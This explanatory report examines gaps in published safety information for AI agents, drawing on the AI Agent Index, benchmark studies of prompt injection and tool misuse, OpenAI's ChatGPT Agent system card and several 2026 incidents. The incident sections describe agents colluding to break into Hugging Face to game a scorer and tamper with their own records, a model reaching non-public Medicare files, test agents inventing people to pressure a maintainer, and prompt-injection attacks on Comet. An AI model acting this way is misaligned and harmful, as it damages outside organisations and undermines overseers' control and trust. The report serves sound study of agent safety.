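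HubSpot cites SOC 2, GDPR and HIPAA for compliance. GDPR is a European Union law on data protection, and HIPAA is a United States law on health information. SOC 2 is a type of audit report in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls over customer data, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a security overview from before Breeze existed, HubSpot (2021) said its SOC 2 controls govern the availability, confidentiality and security of that data.

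ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and many of HubSpot's competitors are certified to it. A certified company has shown an outside auditor that it identifies risks to its information, chooses controls and reviews them regularly. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, takes a similar approach to managing AI. Twenty-five of the 30 agents have at least one documented compliance standard, but only five have published internal safety results.

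General compliance audits are valuable to a business that is about to hand over its customer records, because they can show that the vendor controls access, keeps logs and has a plan for outages. They do not measure how often an agent follows a malicious instruction or takes an unwanted action, so the Index excludes them from its third-party testing field.

If a shop uses a Breeze agent to answer questions on its website, a visitor could type a message designed to make the agent reveal another customer's order. *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, an undated profile by the security company Adversa AI, points out that Breeze agents can receive messages from anonymous visitors, read customer records and send information outside the business. An attacker needs all three abilities. An accountant could complete a SOC 2 audit without testing the agent with such a message.

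A penetration test could include one, so the missing details of HubSpot's test matter. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from PacketLabs. According to Adversa AI, however, PacketLabs found that the overall risk was low but that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection. Adversa cites HubSpot's documents and the Index's entry on Breeze, so a summary of the results may have been public.

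Adversa's profile warrants some caution because it gives Breeze two different overall scores, 4.01 and 2.93. Even if the profile describes the test correctly, the shop could not tell from "low overall risk" how many attacks PacketLabs tried or how many succeeded.

HubSpot also publishes a card for the product. In *Breeze Agents*, HubSpot links its security controls to three outside frameworks, one from the US standards institute NIST and two from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Two of the controls it names for its customer-service agent are that the model provider retains no data and that no customer data is used to train other companies' models. These two controls protect privacy but do not limit what the agent does with the data while it is working.

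Customers design the finished agents on HubSpot's platform, so HubSpot can't test every agent they might build. This reasonably explains some of the missing safety information. HubSpot could still test its own templates with their default settings and publish the results, so customers would know what they were starting from.

At least one enterprise company, Salesforce, goes beyond compliance. Its *How we build trusted AI* describes red-teaming for unsafe outputs and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. A Salesforce report on a website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adds that the company's testers write prompt-injection attacks and that employees adopt invented personas to look for bias. Both documents are undated. They cover Salesforce's AI generally, so under the Index's rules they would not count as safety evaluations of Agentforce.

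### Chinese developers

Five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. According to the paper's text, only one of the five has published a safety framework and only one documents compliance with a standard. The researchers name Z.ai as the exception. Manus is not in this group because its developer is incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

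Staufer and colleagues caution that Chinese companies may follow safety practices without documenting them publicly. Two native Chinese speakers checked the findings on safety frameworks, including documents available only in Mandarin, so language is unlikely to be the main reason for the missing documentation. Companies may give regulators or business customers information that they don't publish.

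The figures for safety frameworks are also inconsistent. In a chart in the conference version, Staufer and colleagues report that 40% of Chinese agents have a safety framework, which would be two out of five, but the caption names only Z.ai. The same chart gives 76% for US agents and 75% for the rest. These percentages add up to 21 agents with frameworks, compared with 15 in the text. The chart's figures for compliance standards do match the text: 20% of Chinese agents, 95% of US agents and all four of the others.

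Whichever framework figure is right, the Chinese agents have fewer published frameworks than the American ones. But the comparison rests on five products, and some of these developers are open in other ways. Alibaba and ByteDance publish their agents' scaffolding code, which most of the American companies in the survey do not. Outside experts can inspect that code for weaknesses, but it does little to help ordinary customers find out whether anyone has done so.

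### Has disclosure improved since 2024?

The first edition of the AI Agent Index described 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024. The percentages in the 2025 edition seem to show progress over those in the first.

| Published information | 2024 Index, 67 systems | 2025 Index, 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy or framework | 13 (19.4%) | 15 (50%) |
| Internal safety evaluations | 5 (7.5%) | 5 (17%) |
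| External safety testing | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

For external testing, the 2025 column counts only the three agents that the researchers name as having documented tests. Counting every agent with any information in that field would raise the total to seven, or 23%, so the size of the apparent improvement depends heavily on the definition.

Both editions list five systems with internal evaluations. The percentage more than doubled only because the 2025 list is less than half as long, and the researchers shortened it in a way that favours companies likely to publish safety documents. The 2024 list did not use the $1 billion valuation test and included 18 academic projects.

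The 2024 figures depend heavily on which systems are counted. If those 18 projects had none of the three kinds of safety information, removing them would raise the 2024 figures to 27% for safety policies, 10% for internal evaluations and 12% for external testing among the remaining 49 systems. The external testing figure would then be higher than the 10% for 2025, even though no company had changed what it published.

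The kinds of product covered also changed. Three-quarters of the 2024 systems specialised in software engineering or computer use, and the list also included robots. The 2025 edition excludes specialist agents and includes 13 enterprise platforms. The researchers left out IBM's watsonx in 2024 because they judged it no more agentic than ChatGPT was at the time, but they included watsonx Orchestrate in 2025.

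The questions also differ. The first edition has a question about "safety and/or responsibility policies", and the second has one about an "AI safety/trust framework". To measure a trend, researchers would have to follow the same products, or at least the same companies, and ask the same questions in both years. The two editions support only the conclusion that published safety evaluations were uncommon in both samples.

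### What developers have published since

Some developers have disclosed more since the survey. According to Callahan in *The Wall That Holds*, Anthropic published an account on 25 May 2026 of how it contains Claude. The account covers two of the company's agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

In that account, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of the agent's permission requests and paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. The company has since built an "auto mode" that approves safer actions automatically, and it uses sandboxes and similar boundaries to limit what the agent can do. It acknowledged that any defence that estimates whether an action is safe will sometimes miss a dangerous one.

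The 93% figure is much more informative than a statement that the agent asks for permission, because it describes how a safeguard works in practice with real users. No test of the model alone could have produced it. The figure doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. It also doesn't narrow the gap between the best- and worst-documented products, because it comes from the developer of the one agent that already had all eight safety fields filled.

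The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has also published an undated brief on securing agents, which sets out emerging practices for models, guardrails, scaffolding and tools. The brief may help developers build safer products, but customers can't learn from it which of these practices a particular agent follows.

A later survey suggests that public evidence was still limited in mid-2026. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (3 June 2026) reported on AIRQ, the rating scheme that Adversa AI also applied to Breeze. AIRQ gives credit for controls that outsiders can verify from public sources, but not for confidential documents. Many vendors claimed to have controls, or customers expected them to, but the technical evidence was weak.

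The 11% can't be compared directly with the Index's figures, because Adversa chose different agents and set its own pass mark. Help Net Security also reported that an agent's ability to execute tools explained 76% of the variation in its "blast radius", the damage an attacker could do after taking control of the agent. Part of that relationship probably comes from the scoring method, since Adversa counts the ability to run code when it calculates the blast radius.

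Its practical recommendation, that companies require documented and tested sandboxing before buying an agent, is easier to accept. At the end of 2025, only nine of the 30 agents in the Index had documented sandboxing.

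## Why does a safety report on the model not cover the agent?

A safety report on the model describes only one part of the agent. Staufer and colleagues argue that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, as well as its model's capabilities. Policies presumably include the rules about what the agent may do and when it must ask a person. If this argument is right, a model could reliably refuse harmful requests in a chat window and still do harm as an agent. A company that chose the agent because of the model's report would then have less protection than it thought.

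### Adding powers to a chatbot

Suppose a small hotel uses a chatbot to draft replies to its guests. The underlying model has passed its developer's safety tests, and an employee reads every reply before sending it. The hotel then gives the chatbot four new powers, one at a time.

With web access, the model can look up train times and local events, but it also reads text by strangers, who may have planted instructions in it. A test in which the user types harmful requests into a chat would miss this risk, because the hotel's staff have asked for nothing wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI published a comparison of the two situations, using attacks by GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find weaknesses. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded when it wrote to the GPT-5.6 Sol model as a user,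 and 3.77% succeeded when it hid instructions in material the model received through a tool. The scenarios also differed, so tools may not explain the whole gap, and neither figure is the chance of a breach in a real product.

Web access can also make a model refuse less often when nobody is attacking it. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) tested five models on two benchmarks for bias and two for harmful requests. The models refused less often once they could retrieve text from Wikipedia or the web, and adding a safety instruction only partly reversed the drop. The paper suggests that instructions such as "search the web" steer a model towards finishing the task. A refusal rate measured without web access could therefore make the agent look safer than it is.

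The hotel then lets the agent keep notes from one day to the next. A malicious page the agent reads on Monday could now leave a false note, such as a wrong address for invoices, that the agent uses three weeks later for a different guest. A test that starts with an empty memory and ends with the conversation would miss this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. In one experiment Chu cites, attackers who could only send queries planted entries in an agent's memory with a success rate of 98.2%, though this figure doesn't measure any harm that followed.

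Then the hotel stores its passwords so the agent can log in to the booking system and pay suppliers. An agent that is hijacked or makes a mistake could now cancel reservations or send money to a stranger. A test of the model can measure how often the model obeys a planted instruction, but the damage depends on what the hotel lets the agent access. TechRepublic describes a test on Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office. GPT-Red got Vendy to cut its prices, cancel someone else's order, and offer something worth over $100 for 50 cents. A chatbot with the same weakness could have quoted a wrong price, but it couldn't have changed the prices or cancelled the order.

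Finally, the hotel sets the agent to start whenever an email arrives, including at night, when nobody is there to approve a payment or notice something odd. A developer may have tested whether the model asks before it acts, but asking helps only if someone is there to answer. An attacker can also choose when and how often the agent runs. If each malicious email had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 54% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and filters in the product might stop many of them, but the success rate for one attempt can still understate the risk.

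Some of these examples support Staufer's argument better than others. A model developer can simulate hostile web pages, as OpenAI did, and could simulate a memory too. But the developer can't test the hotel's permissions or night-time settings, because it doesn't know what they are.

### Testing the same model with and without tools

AgentHarm (Andriushchenko et al., 2025), an early benchmark for harmful agents, gave models tools and explicitly malicious tasks. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that the models were "surprisingly compliant". It also describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model had refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the figure is better evidence of what a determined user could achieve than of what happens by default.

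*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) makes a more direct comparison with recent models. The researchers sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first directly and then through five agents made for scientific research. They tried plain requests and several attacks, including an adaptive one that rewords a request based on the model's earlier answers. The table shows how often three of the models gave harmful answers.

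| System | GPT-5.2, plain request | GPT-5.2, adaptive attack | GPT-5.5, adaptive attack | GPT-6 Luna, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 56% | 2% | 2% |
| In CACTUS | 4% | 36% | 60% | 24% |
| In ChemToolAgent | 20% | 76% | 60% | 26% |
| In Biomni | 24% | 76% | 56% | 28% |
| In STELLA | 2% | 62% | 54% | 30% |
| In DrugAgent | 72% | 58% | 38% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 1 of 50 plain requests on its own and to 36 of 50 inside DrugAgent. A laboratory could not have learned from a safety report on GPT-5.2 that DrugAgent would raise the rate this much, or that STELLA would leave it unchanged. GPT-6 Luna did better with plain requests, and none of the five agents made it more compliant with them. But the adaptive attack worked on up to 30% of requests when the model was inside an agent, compared with only 2% when it was alone.

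These results come from 50 requests in one field. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.5, one of the tested models, rather than a chemist to judge the answers. For plain requests, they counted a failure if any of three answers was harmful, which gives a higher failure rate than a single try would. They ran the adaptive attack only once because of its cost. They also don't know which part of the scaffolding caused the changes. It could be the instructions, the extra context, the tools or the repeated calls to the model.

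Tools can change how safely a model behaves, even with almost no other scaffolding. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and two versions for a model with tools, one of which put extra pressure on the model. The researchers used 20 fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as one that skipped a required approval. Five open models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. With tools and no extra pressure, each model made an unsafe call on 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat.

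Command R 7B, the model with the 10% rate, may have caused less harm mainly because it used its tools less. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Prompt wording probably explains some of the gap between chat and tools, because only the tool versions named specific tools. Adding safety reminders to the standing instructions also lowered the rate, from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. In a real product, the agent's builder usually writes these instructions, so the same model could be much safer in one company's agent than in another's.

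Cartagena and Teixeira found that a model can make a forbidden tool call and then refuse the request in its final message. They tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs with imitation tools, and all six sometimes did this. Even when the models were instructed to check that each action was authorised, it happened in 219 runs, or roughly 5% of those that used these instructions and a request the model should have refused. Some of these cases are milder than they sound, since a model that opened patient records but then declined to reveal them would count. Still, anyone who read only the final message would have thought the model had behaved safely.

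The researchers also tried software that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted the calls just as often, but leaks of personal data fell for all six. The blocking software is part of the product, so a test of the model alone would miss its effect. A report on the model can therefore make an agent look either more or less dangerous than it is.

Researchers have begun to look inside models for the cause. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) measured how well a model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.927 for requests in chat format and 0.834 in agent format. The pattern found in chat scored only 0.740 when applied to the agent format. Gupta and colleagues found that a similar internal signal was weaker with tools in four of their five models. Restoring it prevented 13% to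 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The signal is therefore only part of the explanation.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) also reports low scores, from a joint testing exercise in which two models working as agents passed about 46% and 23% of the safety tests on average. The best results for any model and type of risk were 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested conversations. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two exercises used different models and tasks and the agents often failed for technical reasons.

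The largest of these experiments, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), found much smaller effects. It used 60,112 scored tests of six models, covering bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Two common types of scaffolding each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. A third, which splits a task into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. The test itself probably caused at least some of that drop, because this scaffolding often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and changing the question format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points.

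The results varied widely between models. With the third type of scaffolding, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the sycophancy test, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Gringras therefore also recommends testing each configuration. The experiment measured what models write, not what they do with tools, so it doesn't contradict the results on unsafe tool calls. But it is evidence against any claim that turning a model into an agent generally makes it less safe.

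### What OpenAI tested in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, published with the product in July 2025, is the clearest example of an agent-specific report among the few that the Index credits. ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer with a visual browser, a text browser and a terminal, and can connect to services such as Google Drive. The card includes ordinary model tests, such as whether the model refuses hateful requests, and tests that make sense only for an agent. The table compares some of the results with those of Operator o3, a version of OpenAI's earlier browser agent.

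| Test | ChatGPT Agent | Operator o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores planted instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Resists attempts to extract data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Resists attempts to make it fetch private data and send it out | 67% | 75% |
| Asks the user before an action that needs confirmation | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 98% |

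ChatGPT Agent did worse than its predecessor in four of these five tests. OpenAI says the 91% is an underestimate because of problems with the test. For the most serious actions, the agent asked almost every time, scoring 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. Results like these can inform practical decisions. If the hotel knew the model had failed a third of the tests in which an attacker tried to make it fetch private data, it might not connect its email.

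Several of the safeguards exist only in the product, so a test of the model alone would not show them. In "watch mode", the agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation while the agent is logged in to something sensitive, such as a bank account. OpenAI restricted the terminal's network access mostly to downloading images and certain datasets. It also turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, so that an attacker could not use the agent to steal what was stored there.

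The card is most thorough about biological weapons. Outside testers tried to break the safeguards of the product, not just the model, and the UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked broadly on early versions, all of which OpenAI patched. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on similar tests and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. During part of SecureBio's testing, the product apparently changed. The agent began to answer after one short step instead of a long series of actions, and the agent's scores fell below those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Outside experts may therefore be testing something that is about to change, even when they have access to the finished agent.

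The card's biggest omission is how often prompt injection succeeds against the complete product. OpenAI says its injection scores cover only the model's behaviour, not the filters, confirmations and other defences around it. The real success rate may be much lower than the table implies, but customers can't tell. The card also doesn't give the number of cases behind each percentage, or a separate injection score for connected services such as Google Drive. OpenAI hired several cybersecurity organisations to attempt injection attacks, but it doesn't name them, and it withheld the details to avoid helping attackers.

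The card also has no section on misalignment, the possibility that the agent might pursue aims its user and developer did not intend. Memory was off at launch, so the card can't show what would happen with it on. OpenAI wrote that it might later change its decisions on memory, watch mode and the terminal, and any such change would make part of the card outdated.

### Who could test the whole agent?

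OpenAI could test ChatGPT Agent unusually thoroughly because it built the model and the scaffolding and hosts the computer the agent works on. Most agents depend on several companies, and each has only some of the access and information needed for a full test.

| Party | What it controls | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and built-in refusals | The instructions, tools and permissions in other companies' agents |
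| Agent builder | The scaffolding, default tools and approval rules | Details of the model's training, and each customer's settings |
| Deployer, such as the hotel | The data, passwords and triggers it gives the agent | Access to the model and scaffolding, and often the skills to test them |
| Tool provider | What the tool does and the text it returns | Knowledge of which agents use the tool and what else they can reach |

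HubSpot's customers configure their own agents in Breeze. Staufer and colleagues report that Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models and chooses between them automatically. OpenAI doesn't know what a customer's agent will do, and the customer can't inspect the model. On nine other platforms and products, customers can choose between models from several companies, so testing an agent with one model, such as Claude, doesn't show how it behaves with another, such as Gemini.

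Even a model's name may not identify which version was tested. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to its model report, OpenAI said ChatGPT was getting new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. Its agent products Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the July versions. Someone checking the safety of Codex in August could easily have read the update, which covered a different version of the model from the one Codex used.

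Tools can come from yet another company. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A programmer can write one tool for any agent that supports MCP, so the hotel could add a restaurant-booking tool that neither the agent's builder nor the model's developer has ever seen. The model gets its description of the tool from the tool's provider, and Chu warns that a malicious provider could hide instructions there that make the agent hand over private data. The provider could also change the tool after the hotel has tested it. An agent that supports MCP may still not accept every tool, and many companies promote their own connectors instead.

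Chu offers a theorem that a safeguard at one layer of an agent, such as the model, cannot detect an attack confined to another layer, such as memory. This is a useful warning against relying only on the model's refusals. But the theorem assumes the layers are separate, and a real safeguard can cover several. OpenAI's monitor for biological risks, for example, scans the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the final answer. Only a company with access to all of these can run such a monitor or test how well it works.

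### The case for testing models

Most of the surveyed agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so an improvement to one model can reach many products at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests with instructions planted in search results and other tool outputs, GPT-5.1 resisted 42% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91%. A hotel booking agent would probably become safer if its builder switched from the older model to the newer one and changed nothing else. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models.

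Model developers also have resources that most builders lack. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. A small company selling a booking agent could not repeat that work, and it would make little sense for hundreds of such companies to try. Builders such as HubSpot also cannot test everything their customers might do.

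Model reports have also become more relevant to agents since the Index's cut-off date. The GPT-5.6 card covers whether the model overwrites a user's data and whether it asks for confirmation when operating a computer. OpenAI also disclosed that, in programming tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though it still did so rarely. A builder that knows this before switching models could tighten its approval rules.

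These are good reasons to test models thoroughly, and they weaken any suggestion that a model's report is of little use for judging agents, but the agent still needs to be tested as well. In Lee's experiment, the recent models GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Luna resisted almost all of the adaptive attacks on their own, yet both did worse inside all five research agents. When many products depend on a few models, an update that makes one model less safe can affect many of them at once, just as an improvement can.

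A builder can still test its default settings, as HubSpot could with its templates, and state which settings it has not tested. Lee and colleagues recommend comparing the agent with the model alone, and repeating the tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or scaffolding change. A basic comparison need not be expensive. With only 50 plain requests, they found that DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers by 70 percentage points.

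## Would more disclosure have warned of later incidents?

Fuller safety reports would probably have helped people who used Perplexity's browser, Comet, in 2025. They would have helped much less with the best-known incidents of 2026, because most of those involved agents that were in training or testing and not for sale. Faster incident reports would have been more useful for those, though companies could have reported only the incidents they had noticed.

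### The flaws in Comet

Perplexity knew about serious weaknesses in Comet before it released the browser. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test that Perplexity commissioned. In April 2025 the testers showed that if a user asked Comet's assistant to summarize a malicious web page, the page could make the assistant send the user's Gmail messages to an attacker. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch".

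Trail of Bits published its account on 20 February 2026, about ten months after the test and a day after the Index paper appeared. Staufer and colleagues had found no outside testing of Comet, and none was public at the end of 2025. But a customer who took this to mean that no outsider had tested the browser would have been wrong.

Comet still had prompt injection flaws after the audit. On 25 July 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported another one to Perplexity. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib showed that a comment on a Reddit page could lead Comet to give an attacker the information needed to take over the user's Perplexity account. Again, the user only had to ask for a summary. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August, and Brave published the details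 a week later. The researchers then retested Comet and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed the flaw.

Perplexity has said that it patched Comet's flaws and that they harmed no users, and it objected to the Index listing them as incidents. The flaws may have harmed no one, although a user whose emails an attacker had copied might never find out. The company also seems to have dismissed some later reports too quickly. According to PPC Land, Perplexity allegedly saw "no security impact" in a flaw that could leak details from a user's email or calendar to an outsider.

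A short summary of the audit, published at launch, would have helped users decide whether to stay logged in to their email while Comet read unfamiliar pages. It could have named the risky task and given the share of attacks that still worked after the fixes. Other researchers would also have had a better idea of what to retest.

Brave waited 26 days before publishing to give Perplexity time to repair the flaw. Allowing time for repairs does not explain the much longer delay in publishing the audit if Perplexity closed the gaps before launch. The account Trail of Bits eventually published contains no success rates, so readers still can't tell how well the fixes worked.

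### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Unlike a Comet user, Scott Shambaugh had not chosen the agent that caused him trouble. In February 2026 it proposed changes to an open-source project and then published its "hit piece" about him on its blog. Shambaugh wrote that the agent was trying to force him to accept the changes. Free Malaysia Today reported that an anonymous person who claimed to own the agent later denied any part in the attack, saying they had only given it general instructions to contribute to open-source projects.

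Nobody can test that claim without the agent's instructions and logs. If it is true, the agent turned a routine task into a personal attack unprompted. Otherwise, the owner may have used the agent as cover. Because the owner is anonymous, it is also hard to say which safety report, if any, they could have read.

A good report might still have helped a careful owner. If the developer had tested what its agent did when people rejected its work, and had found that it sometimes published complaints about them, the owner could have required approval before each post. The finding would not have helped Shambaugh if the owner had ignored it. Staufer cited the case as an example of memory and tools combining to produce actions that users might not have intended. That description fits the owner's account, but it is weak evidence that missing documents contributed to the harm.

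### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to keep each agent isolated, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that one of them had set up without permission. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

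OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack's main phase quickly joined it anyway. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data also showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions.

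Two of the investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, took no payment from the company and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine earlier incidents that occurred during training.

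Some published evidence already pointed to such incidents. METR had reported in May that agents often cheated on hard tasks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings, gives a cheating rate of at least 16% among successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, and says that about 25 of 44 incidents METR analysed involved deception. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, one of the models in the ExploitGym test, acknowledged that the model occasionally took actions nobody had requested.

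Hugging Face would not have learned from any of this to expect hundreds of cooperating agents. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised them, so a customer could hardly have predicted it from a system card.

OpenAI had more specific information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out "for a second time" until Hugging Face announced in July that unknown AI models had hacked it. The staff therefore seem to have known about an earlier breakout. A public warning after the earlier breakout might have led other companies to watch for automated attacks, but it couldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not noticed.

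### The Australian Medicare portal

The Medicare breach happened on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI model doing an ordinary research task on public healthcare costs in Australia reached files that the government says were not public. The files were on a statistics site for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the site also lets anyone download health statistics anonymously. OpenAI and the government both said there was no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

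OpenAI said the model had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining his claim in late September.

A safety report on OpenAI's model could not have identified this weakness in advance, because the weakness was in the government's system. At best, the report could have warned that the model sometimes bypassed barriers when it couldn't find the data it was looking for. That would help a business deciding whether to use the agent, but the Australian government had not chosen to use the agent on this site. The government needed prompt notice of the breach so that it could fix the weakness and preserve its logs.

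### The UK tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had earlier helped OpenAI find weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, had an incident of its own in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

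The count of 19 actions is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because most of them were part of one sustained line of activity. The share of runs in which a model went beyond the test is easier to compare. It was nine of 43 (21%) for Mythos 5 and one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even these rates apply only to unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents sometimes overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

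Experts disagreed about how to interpret this. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She argued that talk of AI "going rogue" could obscure the human decisions behind such incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more worried because he thought similar behaviour in several developers' models pointed to a problem that is hard to fix. Mitchell's objection applies well to the AISI and ExploitGym tests, in which people had set the agents hacking tasks, but less well to the Medicare breach, where the task was to research healthcare costs.

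A better public system card would probably not have prevented the AISI incident. The developers had already given AISI far more access to their models than any customer gets. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. News of similar incidents elsewhere might have prompted it to reconsider sooner.

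### Incidents at the most open companies

Several of these incidents involved models from the companies that report most about safety. OpenAI's models were involved in the Hugging Face, Medicare and AISI incidents, and Anthropic's were also involved in the AISI incident. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude also broke into outside companies during tests. A company can therefore publish more about safety than its competitors and still lose control of its agents.

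Openness may still be useful, and companies that disclose less may not have safer agents. These three companies build some of the most capable models and test them heavily, so they have more opportunities to find alarming behaviour. They also attract more attention from reporters. The lack of similar stories about a sparsely documented agent such as Moonshot AI's Kimi may only mean that nobody has looked or published what they found.

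Even if developers had filled in every field, the Index would also have missed most of these incidents, because it excludes agents that are not publicly available. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and some ran on an unreleased model. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of training and evaluation activity, so that agent was apparently not a product that a customer was using either. AISI used models in configurations that were not on sale.

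Customers still have reason to care about what happens in tests, because the same models often end up in products. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was involved in both the Hugging Face attack and the AISI tests, and runs in ChatGPT and Codex. Products have filters and approval steps that the tests lacked, and AISI said it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The incidents could reasonably lead a customer to ask how well those filters work, but they don't predict what the product will do.

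### When the public found out

Google took longer than its competitors to disclose its test incidents. In May 2026, Gemini broke into three companies' systems during an exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Irregular had accidentally left internet access open, and the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real one. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant AI companies in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it.

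Google said that Gemini stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company. In The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Google also said it had made sure the three organisations knew. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), citing other outlets, reports that Google did not tell the public because it regarded the episode as "mistaken identity" and not as misalignment.

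Google has a point, since Irregular's mistakes made the break-ins possible. But other companies running similar tests needed to know about the risk, whatever Google called it. Anthropic handled nearly identical events differently, disclosing on 30 July that the same configuration error at Irregular had let its models hack three organisations. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reported that two of the three had not noticed.

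| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer or tester knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's break-ins | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 24 September |
| Hugging Face | 10–13 July | July, after Hugging Face's announcement | July |
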